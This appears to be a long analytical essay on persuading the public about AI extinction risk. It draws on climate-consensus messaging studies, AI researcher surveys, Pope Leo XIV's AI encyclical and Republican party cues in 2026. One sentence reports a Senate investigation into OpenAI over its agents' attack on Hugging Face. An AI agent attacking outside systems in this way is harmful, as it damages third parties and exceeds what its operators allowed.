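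Among the 847 participants who received no other information, each extra point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 of a point. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who accept climate change by 0.15 and their perceived bias by 0.11. Taking agreement as a sign of skill and bias is sensible, since competent people and conspirators both tend to agree with one another. These inferences about the scientists accounted for 45% of the message's total effect on belief, but only 40% and 9% in two further samples.

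When the imagined level of agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. Some of those drops must be noise, because a careless movement of the slider would count, but some people may also find near-unanimity suspicious.

The researchers gave another group a paragraph on the long history of climate science. These participants thought the scientists were more skilled, and their belief in climate change was about 2.4 points higher at any given level of agreement. AI researchers would find it hard to write such a paragraph about extinction, since they have no record of tested forecasts. Americans also trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, so they may more readily attribute agreement among AI scientists to bias. Open disagreement among AI researchers makes collusion harder to believe, but in the climate experiment lower agreement still led to lower belief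 on average.

### What visible dissent does

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, told 1,000 Americans about different levels of scientific agreement on an environmental problem. Even a small minority of sceptical scientists reduced support for addressing it. Support fell significantly when participants heard that 80% of scientists agreed instead of 98%, according to Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*.

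Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes near-total agreement by default. That seems to contradict the gateway studies, in which people guessed that about 67% of scientists agreed before they saw any message. Both findings can be true if people rarely think about disagreement among scientists until someone asks them for a number. If so, a consensus message helps people who already have doubts but may introduce doubt in others.

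Logemann and colleagues tested the effect of misleading dissent by showing some participants the website of a debunked petition in which 31,487 American scientists supposedly reject man-made climate change. In the larger of two experiments, with 755 people, those who saw the website estimated scientific agreement at 63%, compared with 72% in the control group. Their support for climate action was 0.2 points lower than the control group's on a seven-point scale.

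The petition persuades readers partly because 31,487 sounds like a lot and few readers know how many American scientists there are. The signatories of the 2023 statement on AI have far more relevant expertise, but their names also don't show what share of experts agree, and a sceptic could collect hundreds of names for the opposite view.

### What AI researchers agree on

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses.

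Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

These numbers depend on who answered. About one in ten of those invited responded, and worried researchers may have been keener to do so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If only 30% of all those invited would have given a 10% chance or more, those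 researchers would have to be about 2.4 times as likely to respond as the rest to produce a figure of 51%, which is possible but a large difference.

Bias could also make the survey understate concern. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less, and several of those researchers have been among the most vocal in warning about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

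The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than the sample does. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The two events sound nearly identical, so the 56-year gap suggests that researchers don't have firm estimates to report. In September 2026, Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

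Experts agree more readily on dangers that fall short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In late 2025, its 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But the study's examples of "catastrophic" were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded, so it is a misuse of the study to quote it as evidence about extinction.

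A newer and much smaller survey found both hope and worry among AI researchers. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 of them in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly two-thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. Just under 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down.

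### The sceptics

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Climate scientists are not comparably divided over whether humans are warming the planet.

Sceptics also disagree with one another. LeCun has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares that doubt but has called for strict regulation of AI, so opponents of regulation can't easily cite him. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction are too vague to prove or disprove, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates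 in both microbiology and computer science, doubts one proposed route to extinction, in which an AI system makes a lethal virus. He compared the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse.

Xing's objection is the most useful of these to a listener, because it concerns a specific step that other biologists can assess. Khlaaf's is a fair criticism of how people present the risk, but a danger can be real before anyone knows how to test for it.

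Disagreement this wide doesn't mean the risk is small. If a listener with no idea whom to believe averaged the estimates of nine people who think like LeCun and one who thinks like Yampolskiy, the result would be about 10%. In the climate experiments, participants heard about disagreement over whether a problem existed, and some seem to have concluded that nothing needed doing yet. With AI, the dispute is over how likely a disaster is, and even a modest probability can justify precautions.

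### Being concerned and expecting catastrophe

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. "Most experts expect catastrophe" would not be a fair summary of the survey, because 43% said that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 42% said that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 78% and 43% add up to 121%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

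Someone can worry about a risk and also think it is exaggerated without contradicting themselves. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing should be very concerned, but could still complain that newspapers overstate the danger.

Most experts can think researchers should be concerned about AI risk even if far fewer expect catastrophe. In a group of 100 experts whose estimates matched the AI Impacts results, 49 would put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power below 10%, 25 would put it between 10% and 25%, and 26 would put it at 25% or more. Suppose, for illustration, that 78 of the 100 put it at 2% or more, and that these 78 say researchers should be concerned. At most 26 could expect catastrophe, in the sense of thinking it more likely than not, and some of those 26 probably gave estimates of only 25% or 30%.

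Field also found that the experts fell into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw future AI as an agent that they might not be able to control. The least worried experts also knew the fewest terms from AI safety research. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better might help, but the survey can't show that reading about safety would change a sceptic's mind, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The survey's percentages are also rough, because the response rate was 10% and the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

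### Which consensus messages about AI would be accurate

| Message | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers in a large survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. | Yes, with the date (December 2024) and the response rate (10%) |
| Most AI experts in a small survey said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. | Yes |
| Hundreds of scientists and executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. | Yes, though it gives no share of the field |
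| AI researchers disagree widely about how likely extinction is. | Yes |
| Scientists agree that AI threatens human survival. | No, since 43% of Field's respondents called catastrophic risks overstated |
| Experts expect AI to cause a catastrophe. | No, since at most 26% in the AI Impacts survey could have thought so |
| Scientists have calculated a 10% chance of extinction. | No, since 10% is the middle of many personal guesses and includes loss of power |

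The accurate messages about AI are weaker than the climate one and may not persuade people. People who hear that half of researchers give at least a 10% chance also learn that the other half give a lower one. Field's 78% is lower than the 88% that had no added effect in the 27-country test.

The effect would depend on what people believe beforehand. Hearing that half of researchers see a substantial risk should raise the estimate of someone who thinks only a few cranks worry about AI, but lower that of someone who already assumes that experts are terrified. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before it began, their average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, about three times the average among researchers in 2023. An honest report of expert opinion ought to have calmed many of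 them. Pollsters could learn which belief is more common by asking the public to guess how many AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

Exaggerating the agreement among AI scientists would be risky even for a campaigner who cares only about results. Van der Linden and colleagues note that a consensus message loses some of its power when someone contests it, and critics can easily contest the claim that all AI scientists agree by citing LeCun's disagreement.

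### Consensus messages about beneficial AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on consensus messages about AI, but these messages said that scientists agree about its benefits to society. As in the gateway model, the messages raised participants' estimates of agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and then to more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. Beliefs accounted for more of the effect among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, while hope accounted for more among people who were confident that they can.

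These experiments suggest that the first steps of the model from climate research also apply to AI. They are weaker evidence about warnings, since a message that produces hope may not work the same way as one that produces worry. The effect on support was also indirect, and indirect effects in the climate studies were usually small.

Companies that promote AI could also cite expert opinion truthfully. In Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Experts who are hopeful about AI often also see a serious risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. An advertiser promoting AI and a campaigner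 warning about it could both quote this survey accurately.

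## Religious leaders on climate and AI, from Pope Francis to Pope Leo

Experts disagree about AI and can't give the public a simple verdict, so some people may turn to those they trust for other reasons. Religious leaders are among the most prominent of these. Lab leaders know the technology well, but most Americans distrust them. By contrast, a pope has no special knowledge of AI and no AI company to promote, and many of his followers already accept his authority on how people ought to live.

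An encyclical is a pope's letter of teaching to Catholic clergy and laity. In June 2015 Pope Francis published Laudato Si', the first encyclical devoted to the environment, and several research teams measured how Americans responded. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published one about AI, Magnifica Humanitas ("magnificent humanity").

### What the two popes asked for

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, distinguish the factual claim in Francis's encyclical, that there was "a very solid scientific consensus" that the climate was warming, from its moral claim, that protecting the environment was a religious duty. Francis also asked for policies to cut carbon emissions drastically within a few years. The Church expects Catholics to accept an encyclical's teaching sincerely, but some of its more specific claims can count as "prudential judgments",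 on which Catholics have more room to disagree.

Leo signed Magnifica Humanitas on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical Rerum Novarum, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Rerum Novarum was about workers' rights in industrial economies, so by choosing that date Leo placed AI within the Church's teaching on labour. A summary called *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* lists education, health care, work, social relations and war among his subjects. He warned against lethal autonomous weapons and, in line with the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, wanted several levels of society to share decisions about regulation instead of leaving them to one central authority.

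Most of these concerns are about how people use AI, so a Catholic could share all of them and still think talk of extinction is fantasy. But Leo also called for strong regulation and slower development, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). Many people who fear extinction from AI want the same things.

Leo spoke about catastrophe more directly on 28 September 2026, when reporters on the papal plane asked what the United States and China should do to prevent it. He said he wasn't in panic mode and slept at night. He also said people should take the concerns of "many of the experts" seriously, and that these were not "fake news". He seemed to reject the idea that someone had invented them for financial gain, though his wording was imprecise.

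Both popes relied on experts for their facts. Francis could point to near-unanimity among climate scientists. "Many of the experts" fairly describes opinion among AI researchers, but it is a weaker claim. Even a listener who trusts Leo completely learns little from it about how large the danger is.

### Catholics before and after Laudato Si'

Maibach and colleagues at George Mason and Yale surveyed the same 905 Americans in spring 2015 and again that October, Commonweal reports. The share who said global warming was happening rose from 62% to 66% overall and from 64% to 74% among Catholics, according to Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*. The share of Catholics who were certain of it rose from 31% to 44%, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015).

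The rise among Catholics is large, but the sample included few of them. If about a fifth of the sample was Catholic, that is roughly 180 people, and a 10-point rise among them is a net change of 18 people. A 4-point rise in the whole sample is a net change of 36, so the other 18 would come from about 725 non-Catholics, a rise of about 2.5 points. On these rough figures, the rise was about 7.5 points larger among Catholics than among everyone else.

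Francis visited the United States that September and spoke about the environment at the United Nations, so the October answers reflect the visit as well as the encyclical. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* also mentions severe droughts as a reason belief in global warming rose that year. Comparing Catholics with other Americans largely removes the effect of the droughts, which presumably influenced both groups alike. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the encyclical from that of the visit, because Catholics probably followed both more closely than other Americans did.

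When researchers asked Catholics, most didn't credit the Pope with changing their minds. In the October survey, 12% said his views had influenced their own a lot or somewhat, and another 23% said a little. In a different national survey that year, by the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College, 15% of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced about global warming and 3% said less convinced, with identical figures for Catholics, according to National Catholic Reporter. People often can't tell what changed their opinion, so these answers don't refute the 10-point rise, but they are a reason to doubt that Francis caused all of it.

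Schonfeld and Winter-Levy used a survey that several of the same researchers ran in March and October 2015 to study a narrower group, Catholics who went to church every week. They compared this group with everyone else, including other Catholics. Support for more action on global warming rose more among these Catholics, as did the view that global warming was a religious issue. Those who had doubted global warming also became less firm in their doubts. The evidence for the last two changes is weaker, since chance alone would produce differences that large about 7% or 8% of the time.

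Becoming more certain that global warming was happening predicted greater support for action, but coming to see it as a religious issue didn't. This is surprising, since a pope has authority on morals, not climate science. It also counts against the earlier guess that an in-group messenger should increase support for a law more than it increases belief in a danger. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and people who came to favour climate action for another reason may afterwards have reported being more certain about the facts.

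If the result applies to AI, Leo would gain more support for regulation by convincing Catholics that the danger is real than by telling them they have a duty to care. He is less able to convince them than Francis was, because he has no consensus to cite.

### Conservatives who heard about the encyclical

Before Pope Francis published the encyclical Laudato Si', 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that human activity was changing the climate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* reports these figures from the Pew Research Center. Catholic Republicans who learned about the encyclical thus found that the pope disagreed with most of their party.

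Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*, studied how conservative Catholics responded to Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change. They interviewed 1,381 Americans by phone a week before its release and another 1,374 two weeks after, and compared those who had heard about it with those who hadn't. Liberals who had heard about the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard about it were less concerned than other conservatives. The pattern was the same among Catholics.

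The interviewers also asked how credible Francis was on moral obligations to address climate change. Morality is a pope's own subject, so a conservative could have doubted his science and still rated him highly. Yet conservative Catholics who had heard about the encyclical rated him lower than those who hadn't, while liberal Catholics who had heard about it rated him higher. Li and colleagues conclude that the conservatives protected their existing beliefs by thinking less of the Pope.

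Their comparison can't establish this, because people who hear about an encyclical differ from people who don't. As an invented example, suppose an encyclical changes nobody's mind. Of 100 conservatives, 40 are firm climate sceptics who follow political news closely, and half of them hear about it. The other 60 have milder views, and only 6 of them hear about it. Then 20 of the 26 conservatives who heard about the encyclical (77%) are firm sceptics, compared with 20 of the 74 who didn't (27%). A researcher would find far more scepticism among conservatives who knew about the encyclical, even though it had no effect on them.

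Li and colleagues analysed 602 people they had interviewed both before and after Pope Francis released his encyclical. The 175 who first learned about it between the two interviews didn't become significantly more polarised about climate change, but they still seemed to adjust their view of the Pope's credibility to fit their politics. Conservative Catholics may have been less willing to do this than other conservatives, which suggests that their shared faith partly protected his credibility.

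Landrum and colleagues (2017) used the same panel of 602 to test whether the encyclical had indirectly affected concern about climate change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals* reports that knowing about the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. But people who knew about it tended to find Francis more credible on the subject, and people who found him credible were more concerned. Liberals accounted for most of the increase in credibility. Landrum said the Pope had "excited his base", meaning people already worried about the climate, not Catholics in particular.

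### Three experiments with the Pope's name

Schuldt and colleagues (2017) avoided the problem of who hears the news by randomly choosing which people in a national sample of 1,212 American adults would be briefly exposed to Pope Francis. The exposure made people, especially Republicans, more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. It also made Democrats feel more personally responsible for causing climate change and for helping to limit it. The effects were stronger among people who already knew the Pope's views, which suggests that the experiment mainly reminded them of those views.

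This experiment measured the effect of encountering Francis at all. *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division* (Buckley 2020) came closer to isolating the effect of the messenger. In late 2015, Buckley gave a national sample of Catholic voters either Francis's message about the environment or a similar one from unnamed environmental leaders. Francis's message influenced conservative and very religious Catholics about as much as it influenced other Catholics, so it didn't bring the Church's factions closer together. Its effect depended heavily on what each person already thought of Francis as a leader.

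Myrick and Comfort (2019), in *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, gave 415 people a news story about climate change or poverty, with or without the Pope in it. Political independents responded worse when he appeared. When he was in the story, support for climate policy was stronger among Catholic Democrats but weaker among Catholic independents. Only about 100 people read each of the four versions, and few of them would have been Catholic independents, so the result for that group may not hold up in a larger study.

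| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Maibach and colleagues | The same people in spring and October 2015 | Belief in global warming rose, especially among Catholics |
| Li and colleagues | People who had and hadn't heard about the encyclical, June and July 2015 | Those who had heard were more divided by politics |
| Landrum and colleagues | The same people before and soon after the release | No direct effect on concern, more credibility for the Pope among liberals |
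| Schuldt and colleagues | People with and without a brief, random exposure to the Pope | More people saw climate change as a moral issue |
| Buckley | Similar messages from Francis and from unnamed leaders | The effect depended on people's existing view of Francis |
| Myrick and Comfort | News stories with and without the Pope | Independents responded worse to stories with him |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Annenberg's interviewers called people two weeks after the encyclical's release, when conservative commentators were attacking it. Maibach and colleagues waited until October, after the Pope's visit had given Catholics a more positive reason to pay attention. The studies also measured different things. A Republican who has just encountered the Pope can agree that climate change is a moral issue without becoming more certain that it is happening, even while thinking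 Francis should keep out of politics.

Participants in these experiments, like the students at Yale, were a captive audience. But in the weeks after Laudato Si' came out, only 29% of Americans had heard about it, and many of them probably heard about it from commentators who already had an opinion of it.

### A pope and an AI company on the same stage

Leo presented Magnifica Humanitas himself at the Vatican in May 2026, which is unusual for a pope. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the launch, whereas Francis had no comparable partner from the oil industry in 2015. ABC News describes the event as part of a Vatican effort to engage Silicon Valley about AI's harm to people.

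Olah could help Leo as a messenger by supplying expertise that the Pope lacks, but his presence could also make Leo seem less independent. A listener who believes that warnings about AI are marketing for Anthropic may decide that the company has recruited the Pope. Leo's call for a slowdown only partly counters that suspicion, because Anthropic's chief executive also called for one that September.

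The exchange may also benefit Anthropic more than the Church. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so a company gains a lot by appearing beside someone people consider disinterested. Researchers could test this by showing people the launch with and without Olah and asking how much they trust Anthropic and the Church.

### What the response to Francis predicts for Leo

If Americans respond to Leo as they did to Francis, he will draw much attention but change average opinion only slightly. He would be more persuasive to people who already like him than to people who don't. Some conservative Catholics would resolve the conflict between their pope and their president by deciding that Leo knows little about technology, or even that he is a poor guide to its morality.

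That last prediction is the most doubtful, because opinion on AI was much less partisan when Leo spoke than opinion on climate change was when Francis spoke. In 2015, Catholic Democrats were 38 percentage points more likely than Catholic Republicans to say that people were warming the planet. Ten years later, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about AI. The questions are different, so the comparison is rough, but the contrast is too large for wording alone to explain.

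A Catholic Republican who accepted Pope Francis's view on climate change in 2015 had to disagree with most other Republicans. In the summer of 2026, most Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A Catholic Republican who agreed with Pope Leo about regulation therefore agreed with most of his party, even if he disagreed with President Trump, who has called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo's advice should be easier to accept because it requires disagreeing with one politician rather than with most of one's friends.

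This advantage may already be shrinking. By October 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. Leo's September remark on the plane came during that dispute, and headlines presented it as a contradiction of Trump. The two men had already clashed over the war in Iran, and Leo has criticised the administration's treatment of migrants. Conservatives annoyed with him over those subjects may have dismissed the remark for reasons unrelated to AI. People's existing opinions of Francis strongly affected Buckley's results, so these quarrels could matter more than anything Leo says about AI.

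Whether people see Leo as one of their own also depends on which identity they have in mind. He is American, unlike Francis, and shares a faith with about a fifth of the country. Evangelicals share his Christianity but don't regard him as a religious authority. Strong Trump supporters may see him first as a political opponent, even if they go to Mass every Sunday.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeated interviews, people's expectations of AI barely changed between the spring and summer of 2026. This is weak evidence about the effect of the May encyclical. If the spring interviews ended before the encyclical came out, it caused no general alarm. It could still have affected Catholics, because even a 10-point rise among a fifth of the population would add only 2 points to the total.

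Surveys that follow the same Catholics over time would be more useful, particularly if pollsters split both weekly churchgoers and other Catholics by party. If conservative Catholics grew more worried after May and then rated Leo as less credible after September, that would suggest his message reached them before the political fight did. If they ignored both the message and the fight, the fight probably does little to explain why they ignored the message.

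### Evangelicals who support Trump

Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump, warned him about AI in an open letter in May 2025, a year before Leo's encyclical. They supported AI tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", Time reports. Rodriguez heads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's first inauguration. Moore runs a public relations firm and served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign.

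For a religious Republican, Moore and Rodriguez, unlike Leo, are in-group messengers in both faith and politics. They also had something to lose by pressing Trump to be more cautious, since his AI advisers dismissed such fears. This makes their warning somewhat more informative than the same words from a critic of the president.

Their warning was mild, though. They told Trump that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and that America had to win the AI race, but not "at any cost". They mainly asked him to consider an ethical council on what AI should do. A politician could agree to all of this without slowing any company down. Messengers who need to stay on good terms with their audience may only be able to give a mild warning. Leo can ask for a slowdown because he doesn't need Trump's approval.

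Representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists. Groups with a cause often help sympathetic people reach the press, so this doesn't mean the institute wrote the letter or that the two men didn't believe it. But conservative Christians who trust Moore and Rodriguez could become suspicious if they learned, particularly from an opponent, that a secular campaign group was involved.

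Religious leaders can also make arguments that a computer scientist couldn't make convincingly. In January 2025 the Vatican warned that replacing God with something people made is idolatry, and that AI could be more seductive than older idols because it at least appears to speak. Moore and Rodriguez wrote that most religious traditions warn against a world without work. These arguments could give believers a reason for caution even if they think extinction is very unlikely. But someone who opposes AI as an idol may want different laws from someone who fears that a model will escape, and may worry little about a dangerous system that nobody worships.

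### What Catholics hear from their bishops

Most Catholics don't read encyclicals. In October 2015, after months of publicity, only 18% of American Catholics said they had heard Francis's views on global warming discussed even a little in church, while 56% had come across them in the media. If Catholics also learn about Leo's views from the media, many will hear about his disagreement with Trump before they hear what Leo asked for.

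American bishops may do more this time. The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper, reports that the US Conference of Catholic Bishops has set up a task force to talk to technology leaders and lawmakers about AI, human dignity and children's safety online. On 16 September 2026 more than a dozen bishops met members of Congress and asked for safeguards such as the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill whose Senate version would give companies a "duty of care".

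Parents already listen to their parish about child safety, and bishops can oppose technology companies on this issue without forecasting what AI will become. But child safety is a very different concern from existential risk. A Catholic who hears about AI from a bishop in the next year may come away wanting stricter rules for chatbots that talk to children, but with no more of an opinion than before on whether a more capable system could escape human control.

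## Conservative figures and party signals on AI

In September 2026, Republican voters received conflicting party cues on AI. A party cue is a signal political leaders give supporters about which side of an issue is theirs. When Pope Leo said that fears about AI were not "fake news", Catholic Republicans had to choose between their pope and their president. Other Republicans face a similar choice among politicians and broadcasters on their own side.

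### What conservatives said in September 2026

President Trump gave the bluntest cue. On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*). In another of his six posts that day, he called the fear wilder than "the Global Warming Scam" (Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*). A week later he wrote that the people now saying AI will kill everyone had said the same of global warming (Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026)).

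That is a poor description of the conservatives who warn about AI, but a party cue can influence people even when it is inaccurate. A Republican who has a firm opinion on climate change but none on AI learns from Trump's post which side to take.

Vice President Vance was more careful. He told reporters on the same day that there were "obviously risks to AI" and that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly". But he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* notes that he didn't say what he thought the companies hoped to gain. On the All-In podcast, he told companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein, and meanwhile to give other firms the tools to defend themselves, according to Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026). Vance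 mostly attacks the people who warn of the danger rather than denying it as Trump does, so a voter can agree with him and still be afraid of AI.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and the host of the "War Room" podcast, is as suspicious of the companies as Vance is but draws the opposite conclusion, that Trump should restrain them by executive action without waiting for Congress. He accused them of trying to "cover up the danger" of their products and of using the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel", according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI that month over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.

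The broadcaster Glenn Beck had warned about extinction earlier. In May he compared artificial superintelligence to a hostile alien life form and said nobody would ever be able to control it, because "everything we would do is a baby gate" (Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026)). He described how governments might step in but didn't call for a law. By 30 September he was talking about the industry's debts, and Blaze Media reports that he urged listeners to ask their member of Congress, "If it goes wrong, who pays?" A listener could take that question seriously even if they think talk of extinction is nonsense.

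Many conservatives who fear AI are also uneasy about regulating it. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market advocate who helped Beck write a 2023 book shares nearly all of Senator Sanders' fears about AI. But he is reluctant to call for new regulation because he thinks sweeping government interventions usually create more problems than they solve.

### Republicans who contradict their party on climate

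The case for recruiting conservative messengers rests largely on experiments about climate change. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, attributed corrections of false claims to different partisan sources and found that corrections from Republicans speaking against their party's interest were the most persuasive. Those Republicans were more effective at this than scientists, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*.

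People don't expect a Republican to defend climate science, and that surprise explains why both Republicans and Democrats in the study found these Republican politicians more believable. A shared party could explain only the Republicans' response. Surprise also explained why a criminal who called for stronger law enforcement was persuasive in the 1966 study. For a messenger on AI, sharing the audience's party may therefore help less than saying something the audience didn't expect.

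This position is surprising from a Republican partly because it is politically risky. Benegal and Scruggs point out that few Republicans take it and that it can end a career. Bob Inglis, a congressman from South Carolina, lost the Republican primary in 2010 after he called for action on climate change.

A Republican who warns about AI contradicts the president but probably agrees with his voters. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. The document doesn't name the pollster, so the figures call for some caution. If they are roughly right, a Republican senator can ask for safety rules without much fear of his voters, though he may still fear Trump. He therefore risks less by warning than Inglis did, so his warning is weaker evidence of what he believes.

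Bannon is not a very surprising messenger either. He has spent years attacking powerful elites, so his listeners would expect him to attack the heads of AI companies. A warning from a Republican who had long defended those companies would surprise them more.

The effect found for climate may be weaker for AI. Benegal and Scruggs tested corrections of fact, which work best when there is an agreed fact to appeal to, and there is none for extinction from AI. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is less encouraging even about correcting facts.

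### A month of advertisements in two districts

Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested the idea in an election-style campaign instead of a survey. For one month, they showed online videos with conservative speakers to conservative voters in two congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. They chose these districts because each had a solid mix of Democrats and Republicans, according to Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*.

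*Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) surveyed 1,600 residents before and after the messaging. Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, and many became convinced that people were causing it. The Journalist's Resource reports that some Democrats were persuaded too.

A change of several points is a good result for a month of advertising, but it is small compared with the partisan divide the campaign was meant to reduce. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* cites earlier research in which 83% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress, a gap of 61 points. Surveys before and after a campaign also don't show how long the change lasts, and the sleeper effect is a reason to expect the speaker's influence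 to fade. Goldberg and colleagues caution that people who change their beliefs don't always change their behaviour or the policies they support.

The campaign tailored both the videos' message and their speakers, so it is good evidence that the combination worked on Republicans but weaker evidence that the conservative speakers were the reason. To isolate the speakers' effect, a group planning similar videos about AI would want to run the same script in a third district with a speaker of no known politics.

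### When the other side's leaders drive people away

Inglis's history shows why a well-chosen conservative may not be enough. He said of his early years in Congress that all he knew about climate change was that Al Gore wanted action on it, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me" (The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* (2021)). Gore was the most famous person warning about the climate, but he was also a Democrat who had been vice president, so Inglis associated the warning with the Democratic Party.

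Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that this happened to Republicans on a large scale. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls to track climate scepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They used software to measure news coverage over the same period, including statements by each party's leaders. The most consistent predictor of scepticism, especially among Republicans, was the volume of statements from Democratic leaders. More Democratic statements in favour of climate science were followed by more Republican doubt.

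Changes in public opinion didn't predict later changes in politicians' cues, according to Big Think, and ZME Science (2020) quotes the conclusion that the cues "lead, rather than follow, public opinion". A correlation alone wouldn't show this, because politicians often speak about whatever the public already cares about, and Democrats could have been responding to Republican doubt.

Something else could still have caused both the Democratic messages and the scepticism that followed. When a climate bill comes before Congress, for example, Democrats talk about the climate more and the bill's opponents start to campaign against it, and either could produce scepticism a few months later. To get round this problem, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read a statement of the scientific consensus with a cue from either a Republican or a Democrat. Big Think reports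 that the experiment confirmed the pattern and that such cues made some participants more sceptical.

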